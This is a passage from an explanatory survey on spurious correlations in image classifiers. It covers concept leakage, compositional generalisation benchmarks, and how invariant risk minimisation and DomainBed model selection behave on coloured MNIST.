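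A single number can leak information about other concepts because many values give the same answer. Probabilities of 0.96 and 0.99 both mean that a concept is present, but the model could use 0.96 when a second concept is absent and 0.99 when it is present. In *Towards Robust Metrics For Concept Representation Evaluation*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023) encoded five correlated concepts this way, so that each number revealed all five. The DCI disentanglement score fell only from 99.99% to 99.50%. Their own score, which compares how well each learned concept predicts the others with how well its true value does, rose from 4.7% for clean concepts to 22.6%.

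Correlated concepts raise the same issue as correlated subspaces, because even perfect predictions share information. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, therefore count only the excess as interconcept leakage. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) gives the measure as

max(0, [*I*(*ĉ*ᵢ; *ĉ*ⱼ) − *I*(*c*ᵢ; *c*ⱼ)] / √(*H*(*ĉ*ᵢ)*H*(*ĉ*ⱼ))),

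where *c* is a true concept, *ĉ* a predicted one and *H* the entropy, which puts the result on a common scale. Subtracting *I*(*c*ᵢ; *c*ⱼ) makes the same allowance as the conditional penalty. Two perfectly predicted concepts that agree in 95% of images may share 0.71 bits without counting as leaky.

Supervision alone does not prevent leakage. In an artificial task, Parisini and colleagues trained models to predict two concepts and a label that is positive if either concept is present. When training put little weight on predicting the concepts, the score for the first concept strongly predicted both the label and the second concept. Models avoid this leakage if they pass only a yes or no for each concept to the final classifier and the two stages are trained separately.

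Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also tested a spurious cue. They trained a concept model on dSprites images with an added background colour that matched the class with a probability of 75%. On images without the added colour, the model still predicted the concepts about as accurately as one trained on clean data. But accurate concepts didn't protect it from the cue, because it struggled to predict the label even though the concepts fully determine it. Its impurity scores were also higher, which supports their explanation that the concept numbers had also encoded the background.

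A low leakage score does not guarantee protection either. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares four kinds of concept model on an artificial benchmark, with one training run each. One, ECBM, had zero interconcept leakage, compared with 0.012 for a standard concept bottleneck model. It scored zero because it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts, so it could use a cue without storing it in any concept.

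*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues against eliminating leakage, because lists of concepts are usually incomplete. A model without a concept for scales, for example, may need to store that information elsewhere to recognise reptiles. Espinosa Zarlenga proposes allowing leakage but training the model to predict the label well when a user has supplied the correct value of every concept. The paper accepts that leaked information can include shortcuts, but regards them as a general problem of neural networks.

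This is a fair argument against aiming for zero leakage, but it doesn't solve the problem of the cue. Scales missing from the list and a background colour both count as extra information in a leakage score. Telling them apart requires test images in which the cue is no longer correlated with the label, as in the dSprites experiment.

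## Can networks handle combinations of factors they never saw?

A training set may contain few or no images of some combinations. If 475 photographs show cows on grass and 25 show cows on sand, a researcher can balance the two backgrounds by giving each cow on sand 19 times the weight of each cow on grass. Reweighting is impossible when no photograph shows a cow on sand. A network can then recognise such a cow only by combining what it learned from cows on grass with what it learned from, say, camels on sand. Researchers call this ability compositional generalisation.

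Very rare combinations fall between these cases. In the 3D Shapes training set with σ = 0.2, for example, the smallest object appears at the highest orientation only once or twice in a long training run. Reweighting could in principle balance this pair with the common ones, but each of those one or two images would have to count about 270,000 times. The network would still train on only one or two of the 4,000 images in the complete set that show this size and orientation in different colours and shapes.

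Other combinations in the training data can still help a network handle one that is missing. DiagViB-6 tests this with training sets like the one described earlier, in which only the 2s are limited to a single colour. Eulig and colleagues varied how many classes appear with more than one value of the cue, and found that common vision networks made only limited use of these examples. Counterexamples for some classes therefore do not reliably keep a network from relying on the cue for the others.

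### New values and new combinations

Two lines of earlier work tested this on dSprites, 3D Shapes and similar datasets. From 2021, Montero and colleagues removed combinations of selected pairs of factors from the training data. They found that more disentangled models did not necessarily handle the missing combinations better, though they studied mainly models trained without labels. Schott and colleagues (2022) focused on networks trained with labels, and also tested factor values missing from training. They concluded that many of the design features meant to help networks generalise were not enough.

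These studies are hard to compare because they withheld different amounts from training. Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, therefore introduced a parameter *c*, the smallest number of factor values that any test image shares with its closest training image. They trained more than 5,000 models on six image sets, with *c* as the main variable.

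For 3D Shapes, the networks predict five factors: floor colour, wall colour, object colour, size and shape. The researchers split each factor's values into a lower and an upper part, and remove images based on how many factors have values in the upper part.

| *c* | Images removed from training | What is new in the test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | One or more factors in the upper part | Single values |
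| 1 | Two or more | Pairs of values |
| 2 | Three or more | Triples, though every pair has occurred |
| 3 | Four or more | Sets of four |
| 4 | All five | Sets of five |

At *c* = 1, for example, the upper part contains the last three of the ten colours, the two largest sizes and one of the four shapes. The dividing lines move with *c* to keep the amount of training data similar. The published thresholds imply that 57% to 62% of the images remain for training at *c* = 1 to 4, and 48% at *c* = 0.

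The next table gives test accuracies on the removed images. An answer counts as correct only if all five factors are right. All these networks scored above 99% on new images of combinations that appeared in training.

| Network | *c* = 0 | *c* = 1 | *c* = 2 | *c* = 3 | *c* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0% | 69% | 80% | 62% | 55% |
| ResNet-18 | 0% | 85% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-101 | 0% | 80% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
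| ResNet-101, pretrained on ImageNet | 0% | 68% | 92% | 87% | 98% |
| A separate ResNet-18 for each factor | 0% | 96% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The zeros follow almost automatically from the design. At *c* = 0, every test image has at least one value that never appeared in training. A classifier has one output for each value, and training only lowers the output for an unseen value, so nothing in training leads the network to choose it. Camposampiero and colleagues call this case extrapolation. Schott and colleagues trained their networks to predict numbers instead of classes, so those networks could in principle have predicted a value outside the training range.

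The step from *c* = 1 to *c* = 2 is more informative. A network that stores shape and size jointly, with one code for each pair, can still succeed at *c* = 2 because it has seen every pair. At *c* = 1, it has no code for some pairs. Most convolutional networks and transformers trained from scratch got nearly everything right at *c* = 2 but only 74% to 88% at *c* = 1, which suggests that they had only partly separated the factors.

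Even so, 85% is a good score when all five answers must be right. If the errors were independent, it would correspond to about 97% accuracy on each factor. The test images at *c* = 1 are also easier on average than the definition of *c* suggests. Given the thresholds, 68% of them have exactly two factors in the upper part, so changing one factor would turn them into training images. Only 0.4% have all five in the upper part and share only one factor value with their closest training image.

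Results on the other sets were worse. On dSprites, the ResNet-18 scored 21% at *c* = 1 and 87% at *c* = 2. On MPI3D's photographs of a robotic arm, its accuracy rose from 42% at *c* = 1 to 56% at *c* = 2 and 95% at *c* = 3, then fell to 66% at *c* = 4. Camposampiero and colleagues still got much better results on these photographs than Schott and colleagues had. They cannot say why, because the two studies used different tasks, image processing and networks.

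### When a missing pair is fatal

Networks failed most clearly in a narrower test. The researchers removed about 10% of the combinations of just two factors from the training data, then trained networks to predict those two factors. On 3D Shapes, a ResNet-18 averaged 90% on the missing pairs. On dSprites, where the two factors were shape and size, most networks scored exactly 0% on the missing pairs and 100% on the familiar ones.

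Every shape and every size appeared in training, so these zeros were avoidable, unlike those at *c* = 0. dSprites has only 18 combinations of shape and size, so about two were missing. A ResNet-50 averaged 10.8% over five runs with a standard error of 10.8 points, which means that only one run scored above zero. A model with a separate network for each factor averaged 84%.

Like Montero and colleagues before them, Camposampiero and colleagues found shape and size difficult on other image sets too. Camposampiero and colleagues suspect that the pair is intrinsically hard. This may be because size looks different for each shape. A large heart and a large square cover different numbers of pixels, so a network that judges size by area needs a separate threshold for each shape. It can't learn the threshold for a large heart if it never sees one. A red object, in contrast, has red pixels whatever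 its shape.

Removing a combination also creates a spurious correlation. If large hearts never appear in training, the rule "a heart is not large" holds for every training image but is wrong on every test image of a large heart. A network that has learned this rule will do worse on those images than one that guesses.

Longer training did not help. To check whether networks would learn to handle unseen combinations late in training, the researchers trained a ResNet-101 on selected pairs of factors for up to 240 times as many steps. The networks fitted the training images perfectly but still failed on the combinations missing from the training data.

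Using a separate network for each factor works much better but multiplies the number of parameters. To limit this increase, Camposampiero and colleagues propose attribute invariant networks, which have a separate first layer for each factor and share most of the remaining layers. These networks have 6% to 16% more parameters than a ResNet-18 and raised accuracy at *c* = 1 by an average of 23 points over the image sets tested. On I-RAVEN, a set of simple black-and-white figures, accuracy rose from 11% to 66%.

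### More images or more combinations

In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) ask whether enough data would solve the problem without a special architecture. They distinguish between adding more images of the same combinations and adding new combinations. They take two factors with *n* values each, giving *n*² combinations, and train a ResNet-50 on *k* combinations for each value. They then test whether it can identify both values in combinations it has not seen. The image sets include coloured MNIST, 3D Shapes and dSprites.

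With *n* = 3 and *k* = 2, the networks saw six of the nine combinations in training. They were nearly perfect on these six, but on the other three their accuracy on coloured digits was about 78 points lower. In each image set, accuracy fell much less for at least one factor. On 3D Shapes, accuracy for object colour fell by 17 points. This fits the preference for easier cues described earlier.

The networks may have done so badly on the digits because they learned to use colour to rule digits out. In training, each colour appears with only two of the three digits, so it reliably rules out the third. Every test image shows the digit that its colour ruled out in training. A drop of 78 points from nearly 100% leaves an accuracy of about 22%, below the 33% expected from guessing.

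Uselis and colleagues enlarged the training sets fourfold, up to 30,000 images for coloured MNIST and 3D Shapes, but accuracy on unseen combinations still fell by 60 to 80 points. However, they ran this test with *k* = 1, where each colour appears with a single digit. Both labels then carry the same information, so the network will tend to predict a digit and colour that appeared together in training, and at most one of them can be right for an unseen combination. An average accuracy above 50% would be surprising however many images it had. The result confirms that more data cannot resolve a perfect correlation, but it is weaker evidence about cases where each value appears in several combinations.

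Adding combinations helped much more. The table shows the results as *k* increased, including the accuracy of linear probes fitted to images of all combinations.

| Share of combinations in training | The network's accuracy on unseen combinations | Accuracy of balanced probes |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | About chance | Below 80% |
| 25% to 75% | 60% to 80% | About 100% |
| Over 75% | Above 90% on most image sets | About 100% |

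These figures are somewhat too high because Uselis and colleagues used the test set to choose which saved copy of each network to report. In Camposampiero and colleagues' tests on pairs, the copy that did best on the test set scored about nine points higher on average than the one they chose in the usual way.

Accuracy also improved when Uselis and colleagues increased the number of values per factor while leaving out just one combination per value. They attribute this to the greater variety of classes, but a weaker correlation between the factors could explain part of the gain. As the number of values rises from three to ten, the share of combinations seen rises from 67% to 90%, and the information that colour provides about the digit falls from 0.58 bits to 0.15.

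The share of combinations seen cannot be the whole explanation either, because networks in the dSprites test of shape and size saw about 90% of the combinations and still scored 0% on the rest. Uselis and colleagues used only the hearts from dSprites, so they did not test shape with size on that dataset. The position of the missing values may also matter. Camposampiero and colleagues removed values at the end of each range, such as the largest sizes, and note that a gap in the middle might be easier because a network could interpolate.

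### Adding up the factors

The networks that handled new combinations best had a particular kind of representation. Each value of a factor corresponded to a vector, and the representation of an image was approximately the sum of its values' vectors. Such a representation determines the missing combinations:

**u**(red 2) = **u**(red 3) + **u**(blue 2) − **u**(blue 3).

In networks trained on more than 75% of the combinations, sums of this kind explained over 80% of the variance in the representations. The vectors for the two factors were also nearly perpendicular.

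Uselis and colleagues prove that if the representation is exactly additive and the vectors are sufficiently independent, two combinations per value are enough to fit a linear classifier that gets all the others right. With ten digits and ten colours, this means 20 of the 100 combinations, but those 20 must link all the values together. Suppose that red and green appear only with 2s and 3s, and blue and yellow only with 4s and 5s. Each value has two partners, but a classifier could fit these data by using colour instead of the digit to distinguish the first pair of digits from the second.

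The theorem assumes the additive structure, but in the experiments networks developed it only after training on most of the combinations. Pretraining can provide part of this structure. Uselis and colleagues estimated the vectors from two combinations per value in frozen networks such as CLIP and DINOv2, which were pretrained on very large image collections. With these estimates, they could identify some factors in unseen combinations with over 90% accuracy, but accuracy was much lower for others. CLIP did best on colours and DINOv2 on properties such as shape and size.

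Pretraining helped when Uselis and colleagues left the pretrained layers unchanged, but it lowered accuracy when Camposampiero and colleagues trained those layers further on the restricted combinations. The further training may have damaged useful features, but this explanation is uncertain because the two studies also used different pretrained networks.

### Drawing a new combination

Researchers can also reverse the task by giving a model the factor values and having it generate the image. In *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?*, Farid, Sahay and colleagues (2025) used small pictures that varied in shape (circle or triangle), colour (red or blue) and size (large or small). They trained their models on large red circles and the three combinations that differ from these in one property (small red circles, large blue circles and large red triangles). Of the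 four missing combinations, three differ from the nearest training picture in one property, and the fourth, a small blue triangle, differs in two.

This is the *c* = 1 design again, with three factors instead of five. Each value occurs in training, but some combinations, such as small and blue, do not. Classifiers trained on all eight combinations checked whether the generated pictures had the requested properties.

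Farid and colleagues compared two models that generate a picture piece by piece. The first chooses each piece from a fixed list of codes, and the second predicts continuous numbers. The researchers kept the rest of the setup as similar as possible.

| Model's output | Seen combinations | New, one property away | New, two properties away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codes from a fixed list | 86.7% | 38.5% | 6.2% |
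| Continuous numbers | 90.2% | 64.1% | 46.9% |

If the three properties were chosen at random, 12.5% of the pictures would be right. The model with fixed codes did worse than that on small blue triangles, so it must have been biased towards familiar combinations. Farid and colleagues found the same advantage for continuous outputs in other types of generator. MaskGIT, a well-known model with fixed codes, could not draw the most distant combination even when the learning rate, depth, batch size or training time was changed.

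Less informative labels also made it harder for models with continuous outputs to draw new combinations. The researchers hid each factor's label with a probability of 10%, or replaced exact colours and sizes with two broad categories. Each change made the results worse, and making both was worst. When given the labels for a large blue triangle, such a model might draw a large red one, as in its training data.

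Training MaskGIT to also predict continuous internal vectors for hidden parts of the picture narrowed the gap. Different combinations then also shared fewer of the most influential neurons. Farid and colleagues speculate that continuous objectives may make it easier for the network to keep the factors separate.

### Why reconstruction can succeed where classification fails

These failures do not necessarily contradict Träuble and colleagues' finding that an entangled autoencoder correctly reconstructed practically unseen combinations of size and orientation, because reconstructing an image and classifying it are different tests. An autoencoder receives the new image and only has to encode it in a way that lets the decoder draw it again. A classifier also needs a rule for turning the code into a size, which it can learn only from the training images.

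Suppose an autoencoder stores the sum and the difference of size and orientation, each measured in standard deviations from its average. Size and orientation nearly always match in training, so a classifier can predict size quite well from the sum. A small object with both values at −2 has a sum of −4, but one with a size of −2 and an orientation of +2 has a sum of 0, so the classifier would classify it as medium-sized. The decoder can still reconstruct this object correctly because its difference of −4 distinguishes it from an average object.

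Uselis and colleagues' probe results support this explanation for networks trained with labels. At moderate coverage, balanced probes recovered both factors almost perfectly, while the networks classified only 60% to 80% of the unseen combinations correctly. The networks had encoded much of the necessary information, but their last layers did not use it correctly.

Networks may also fail to reconstruct unseen combinations. Träuble and colleagues' training data contained many examples with moderately mismatched sizes and orientations, from which their model could extrapolate. A model trained without a whole block of combinations has to extrapolate further.

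Even if the network retains the information, it may be hard to use. The balanced probes were fitted to images of every combination, including those withheld from the network, and retraining the last layer on balanced data also requires images of every combination. Both methods can repair a network when a combination is rare, but if it is absent, someone must first find or make images of it.

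## Can these benchmarks show which training methods work?

Rebalancing and last-layer retraining require someone to know the cue and to have images in which it conflicts with the label. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) instead requires training images sorted into environments that differ in how the cue correlates with the label. Arjovsky and colleagues built the 2019 coloured MNIST to test IRM, which raised test accuracy on that task from 17.1% to 66.9%. Later researchers have studied both the method and the test in detail, so IRM is a good case for examining what we can learn from a benchmark score.

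### One classifier for every environment

IRM looks for a representation Φ on which one final classifier *w* is the best possible classifier in every training environment. If *R*ₑ is the average error in environment *e*, the task is to minimise

Σₑ *R*ₑ(*w* ∘ Φ), provided that *w* minimises *R*ₑ(*w̄* ∘ Φ) over all classifiers *w̄* in each *e*.

Colour fails this condition because it agrees with the label in 80% of images in one training environment and 90% in the other, so the best prediction for a red image differs between the two. The digit meets the condition because it agrees with the label in 75% of images in both.

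Solving this problem directly is hard, because each candidate representation requires finding the best classifier in every environment. The practical version, IRMv1, treats the network's output as Φ, fixes the classifier as multiplication by 1, and adds a penalty:

Σₑ [*R*ₑ(Φ) + λ(d*R*ₑ(*w*Φ)/d*w* at *w* = 1)²].

The derivative shows whether the error in that environment would fall if every output were slightly larger or smaller. If it is zero in every environment, rescaling the outputs would not reduce the error in any of them. Without a fixed classifier, the network could avoid the penalty by shrinking the representation and enlarging the classifier to compensate.

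We can calculate the penalty for a network that outputs +*c* for red and −*c* for green. With cross-entropy, the derivative is *c*(σ(*c*) − ρ), where σ(*c*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*c*)) is the probability the network assigns to its answer and ρ is the share of images in which colour predicts the label correctly. The table compares the best colour rule on the pooled data with the best digit rule.

| Rule | Probability given to its answer | Derivative, first environment | Derivative, second environment | Summed error | Summed penalty before λ |
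|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 85% | +0.087 | −0.087 | 0.845 | 0.0150 |
| Digit | 75% | 0 | 0 | 1.125 | 0 |

The colour rule is overconfident in the first environment and underconfident in the second. With λ = 0, the colour rule still has the lower total. The digit rule's total becomes lower when λ exceeds about 19, although a network could also learn a mixture of the two rules.

A very large λ creates another problem, because a network that always outputs 0 also has zero penalty, and only the error term counts against it. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) compares two procedures for optimising IRMv1 on two versions of coloured MNIST. One procedure gave a loss of 0.69 in both training and testing on both versions. This is ln 2, the loss of an invariant but useless network that gives each class a probability of 50% for every image.

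### The two-bit model

Arjovsky and colleagues recognised that their practical penalty might accept predictors that are not invariant, but did not settle whether it does. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) reduced coloured MNIST to two bits and found such predictors.

The label *Y* is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The digit bit *X*₁ is the label flipped with probability α, and the colour bit *X*₂ is the label flipped with probability βₑ, which varies between environments. The error is half the squared difference between the output and *Y*.

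By symmetry, we can describe each relevant predictor with two numbers, *a* and *b*. Its output is *a* times the digit bit when digit and colour agree, and *b* times the digit bit when they disagree. A predictor that ignores colour has *a* = *b*.

The derivative in the penalty is zero when the average of the squared output equals the average of the output times the label. Kamath and colleagues' failure case has α = 0.1 and training environments with β = 0.2 and β = 0.25. The two conditions are then

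0.74*a*² + 0.26*b*² = 0.70*a* + 0.10*b*,

0.70*a*² + 0.30*b*² = 0.65*a* + 0.15*b*.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 0.04(*a*² − *b*²) = 0.05(*a* − *b*), so either *a* = *b* or *a* + *b* = 1.25. If *a* = *b*, both equal 0.8, which gives the invariant predictor, or both equal 0, which gives a useless one. If *a* + *b* = 1.25, then *a* ≈ 0.956 and *b* ≈ 0.294, or the reverse. The next table compares the predictors, including in a test environment with β = 0.9, where the colour usually indicates the wrong label.

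| Predictor | *a* | *b* | Error, β = 0.2 | Error, β = 0.25 | Error in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (ERM) | 0.938 | 0.446 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Full IRM | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Practical form of IRM | 0.956 | 0.294 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

(Kamath and colleagues print 0.28 for ordinary training in the test, but the predictor they give has an error of 0.30.)

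The invariant predictor and the one with *a* = 0.956 both satisfy the practical form of IRM, which selects the second because its training error is lower. This predictor depends on colour even more than the one produced by ordinary training. It is slightly too confident when digit and colour agree and not confident enough when they disagree. The derivative measures only the average, where these two errors cancel. The predictor fails the full IRM condition because an output of 0.956 corresponds to an average label of 0.946 in one environment and 0.929 in the other.

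Adding more environments would not help, because both sides of the condition change linearly with β. A predictor that satisfies the condition at two values of β therefore satisfies it at all of them.

Solving the same equations for other values of α shows that these false solutions exist only when α(1 − α) ≤ 1/8, or α below about 14.6%. The 2019 recipe flips 25% of the labels, and Kamath and colleagues confirm that the practical form finds the correct predictor at that noise level. The benchmark's noise level therefore happened to suit the method, at least in this simplified model. Coloured MNIST normally uses cross-entropy, and the threshold could be different for that loss.

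Accuracy would not reveal the failure either, because all the predictors in the table except the last follow the digit whenever it disagrees with the colour. They are therefore right 90% of the time in every environment, and only their confidence is wrong.

Trained networks show a similar pattern on the second coloured MNIST version in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*. With the optimisation procedure that did not collapse, IRMv1 had a loss of 0.17 in training and 0.47 in testing, compared with 0.22 and 0.24 for the paper's ideal reference model. IRMv1's lower training loss suggests that the network was still using colour, though imperfect optimisation could also be the reason.

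### Several cues and unfamiliar environments

Coloured MNIST has one spurious feature and two training environments. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analysed the case of more spurious features. In their model, the core features have the same relationship to the label in every environment, while the averages and variances of the spurious features can differ between environments. They assume unlimited data from each environment, so the failures they find do not come from small samples.

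If the network and the process that generates the images are both linear, IRM finds the best invariant predictor when there are more environments than spurious feature dimensions. With fewer environments, the solution relies on spurious features. There is even a predictor that uses only spurious features and has a lower training error than the best invariant one.

A small example shows why. Suppose that a core feature averages +1 for cows and −1 for camels, and that two spurious features have these averages:

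| | First spurious feature | Second spurious feature | Their sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First environment | ±2 | ±1 | ±3 |
| Second environment | ±1 | ±2 | ±3 |
| Test | ∓2 | ∓1 | ∓3 |

Each spurious feature's relationship with the label changes between training environments, but the changes cancel when the two features are added. If every feature has independent noise of variance 1, the sum misclassifies 1.7% of the training images, compared with 15.9% for the core feature. The sum also passes the test of invariance, yet it misclassifies 98.3% of the test images. A third training environment in which both spurious features averaged ±2 would show that the sum is not invariant, because its average would change to ±4.

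Coloured MNIST meets the condition as narrowly as possible, with two environments for one cue. Photographs can have many cues, and usually nobody knows how many. Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledged that their linear guarantee required the number of environments to grow with the size of the representation, but found two were often enough in experiments.

In the nonlinear case, Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that a predictor can be nearly optimal under the penalised objective and almost identical to the invariant predictor on the training distribution, yet behave like an ordinarily trained predictor in environments that differ enough. It in effect uses one rule near the training data and another elsewhere. If the correlations are reversed in those environments, its accuracy is close to zero.

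This proves that the objective permits such a predictor, but not that training would find it. Kamath and colleagues note that the construction needs environments that barely overlap. In coloured MNIST, red and green versions of every digit occur in all three environments and only their proportions change, so there is no separate region of inputs where the network could use a different rule. A good score on coloured MNIST therefore provides no evidence about this kind of failure.

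### How the correlation arises

The advantage of IRM also depends on how the colour became correlated with the label. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020) compared IRM with ordinary training on four versions of coloured MNIST, using between 1,000 and 60,000 training images.

| Version | How an image gets its colour | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-causal | The colour copies the noisy label, with some flips, as in 2019 | IRM better |
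| Confounded | The colour indicates whether the label was flipped, with some errors | IRM better |
| Hybrid | Some images follow the first rule and the rest the second | IRM better |
| Selected | The colour is random, but images in which it matches the label are more likely to be kept | About equal |

In the selected version, the labels contain no deliberate errors, so the digit predicts them at least as well as the colour does. The correct rule is then also the best rule for the pooled training data, as in BiasedMNIST. Ahuja and colleagues prove that in this kind of setting both methods reach the correct predictor and need similar amounts of data. Knowing the environments therefore adds little to ordinary training.

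In the confounded version, low and high digits are about equally common, so colour alone carries almost no information about the label. Checking the correlation between colour and label would therefore miss the problem. But colour is very informative when combined with the digit, because it indicates when to reverse the digit's usual label. A rule that uses colour this way perfectly is right in 85% of the training images and 10% of the test images.

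The best rule that uses only the digit has an error of 25% on this version. IRM's error was 45%, compared with 70% for ordinary training. IRM wins the comparison, but Ahuja and colleagues admit that its predictions were only marginally better than guessing.

The theory covers linear and polynomial relationships. When the correlation comes from a confounder or from an effect of the label, IRM can come close to the right predictor with enough data, while ordinary training remains wrong even with unlimited data. However, the number of environments required for IRM grows as *n*^*p*, where *n* is the number of input dimensions and *p* is the degree of the polynomial. Ten dimensions and a quadratic relationship require on the order of 100 environments.

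### Choosing the settings

Every method has settings, such as λ, the learning rate and the length of training. Researchers normally try several values and keep the one that does best on held-out validation images. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) points out that this choice is itself a learning problem when the test data differ from the training data. It introduces DomainBed, a testbed that compares methods under three ways of choosing the settings.

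1. **Training-domain validation** sets aside part of each training environment and keeps the model with the best accuracy on the pooled validation images.
2. **Leave-one-domain-out validation** trains a model without one of the training environments, tests it on that environment, and repeats this for the others. It then retrains on all of them with the settings that had the best average.
3. **Test-domain validation**, which they call an oracle, uses images from the test environment.

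For the 2019 task, we can work out which pure rule each method of validation favours.

| Validation | Accuracy of the colour rule | Accuracy of the digit rule | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training domains | 85% | 75% | Colour |
| Leave one domain out | 85% | 75% | Colour |
| Test domain | 10% | 75% | Digit |

The first two methods favour models that rely on colour, which is the behaviour the benchmark is meant to expose. The original IRM model had a training accuracy of 70.8%, about 14 points below the colour rule, so anyone choosing settings on such data would reject it. They would tend to choose a λ near zero, which turns IRM back into ordinary training. Leaving one domain out also means that each model trains on just one of the two training environments, so IRM has no difference between environments to use.

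Test-domain validation solves the selection problem by using data from the test domain, which leaks information about the test. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider it valid for benchmarking, but use it to study methods that have no selection rule. They limit the leak by allowing only 20 choices of settings per method and evaluating only the final state of each network, so nobody can stop training when the test score peaks. But even one comparison can reveal that relying on colour fails in the test.

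The same caution applies to the penalty on output size described earlier. Its settings were also chosen using results from the test environment, so we can't tell how much of its gain on this task would remain without that information.

*Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports the same conflict during training, where saved copies of a network that score well on validation images resembling the training data often do badly in the test. It suggests that many methods may therefore score lower under DomainBed's protocol than in their original papers. Both sets of results can be correct, because DomainBed measures a method together with a realistic selection rule, while the original papers measure what the method can do with well-chosen settings.

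DomainBed's averages also need careful interpretation, because it holds out each environment in turn and trains on the others, while the 2019 experiment held out only the reversed one. The table gives the expected accuracy of an ideal learner that minimises the pooled error, assuming equal environments.

| Hidden environment: colour is right in | Colour is right in the pooled training data | Best rule in training | Test accuracy |
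|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of images | 50% | Digit | 75% |
| 90% of images | 45% | Digit | 75% |
| 10% of images | 85% | Colour | 10% |
| **Average** | | | **53%** |

The 53% average combines two perfect results with one near-total failure, although it looks like the result of guessing. Only the last row shows results for what the 2019 experiment tested.

DomainBed covers nine methods, including ordinary training, and seven image sets, five of them of real images. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random settings for each method and hidden environment and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. They concluded that carefully implemented ordinary training matched the state of the art. This is important for anyone choosing a method, but it does not prove that IRM's objective is useless, since the selection rule can fail to choose a suitable λ.

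A fairer method would be to validate on an environment that differs from the other training environments but isn't the test environment. In their experiments with artificial regression data, Arjovsky and colleagues used one of their three training environments to choose λ. For coloured MNIST, a validation environment in which the colour is right 70% of the time would be enough in principle, because the digit rule would score 75% there and the colour rule 70%. Someone would still have to find such an environment and know that it is a better guide than the others.

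### When there is enough information to learn from

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, ask how much data any method needs to find the core features. They describe the data by *d* features, of which *k* dimensions are core, and measure the difference between environments by γ. If γ is zero because the spurious features behave identically in every environment, their model offers no way to tell the two kinds of feature apart, even with unlimited data. Otherwise, under further assumptions, the number of examples needed from each of *E* environments is proportional to

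*k*(*d* − *k*)/(*E*γ²).

Halving the difference between environments therefore quadruples the number of images needed, and a few very different environments can be more useful than many similar ones. In tests on artificial data with 20 features, four of them core, raising γ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of core features identified from 20%, which is chance, to 100%. In another test, collecting ten times as many examples raised the share from 70% to 100%.

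Even with enough data to identify the core features, finding them can take too much computation. With 20 features, searching all 4,845 possible sets of four needed up to 27 times fewer examples than the best fast method, but this search becomes impractical as the number of features grows. Zhou and colleagues prove that for some families of problems, exhaustive search can find the core feature from an amount of data that is too small for any fast algorithm. The proof assumes that a related search problem is hard, and they stress that it covers specially constructed cases, not typical benchmarks.

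Their coloured MNIST is much milder than the 2019 version. This table shows test accuracy at γ = 0.4.

| Method | 500 training images | 2,000 training images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (ERM) | 69.0% | 90.0% |
| IRM | 72.0% | 91.0% |
| Training that explicitly suppresses colour | 74.5% | 91.5% |
| Greyscale model | 82.0% | 93.0% |

The greyscale model could not score 93% if a quarter of the test labels were wrong. With 2,000 images, ordinary training comes within three points of that score, so this version leaves little room for any method to show an advantage. The greyscale model also gains 11 points from the extra images, which means part of every method's improvement comes from learning the digits better.

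Zhou and colleagues also varied γ, by changing the difference between the environments in how often the colour disagrees with the label.

| γ | Training images | Worst-group accuracy, ERM | Worst-group accuracy, IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 54% | 61% |
| 0.4 | 1,000 | 69% | 76% |
| 0.8 | 2,000 | 76% | 84% |

They take the rising figures as evidence that different environments help, but ordinary training, which ignores the environments, improved almost as much as IRM did. With two equally large environments and γ = 0.8, the colour must agree with the label in between 40% and 60% of the pooled images, so colour barely predicts the label. IRM's lead over ordinary training was seven points at γ = 0, where the environments provide no information according to the theory, and only eight at γ = 0.8. Some other effect of the penalty, such as generally limiting the network's confidence, may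 explain most of this lead. A clearer experiment would keep the pooled correlation fixed and change only how it is divided between environments.

### What each method must be told

The methods in this comparison, like those in earlier sections, received different information, so their scores are not a fair ranking.

| Information | Example | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| The cue itself | Greyscale images, or training that suppresses colour | Someone must know the cue and be able to remove it |
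| The environment of each training image | IRM | The environments must differ, in enough ways to expose every cue |
| The cue's value in each training image | Group DRO, rebalancing | Every important combination must occur in the data |
| The cue's value in a small held-out set | Last-layer retraining on balanced images | The network must already represent the core feature |
| Nothing about the cue | Penalty on output size | The method's assumption about why networks follow cues must be right |

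A method in the last row can still use information about the cue if someone chooses its settings on images where the correlation has changed. A fair comparison therefore has to count the validation data as information given to the method. For example, if a researcher has even a few hundred balanced images for choosing λ, it makes sense to check whether retraining the last layer on them would work better.

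Researchers already have all this information for coloured MNIST. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore rule out using too much prior knowledge on it, since discarding the colour beats IRM. This rule keeps the task meaningful, but it means that the score measures how well a method does under a particular restriction.

### Interpreting a good score

A test accuracy close to 75% on the 2019 task shows that a trained network relies mainly on the digit, even though colour predicts the training labels better. For IRM, this is evidence that the penalty can use a difference between environments in a way that ordinary training does not, but only in the settings tested, with one visible cue and 25% label noise.

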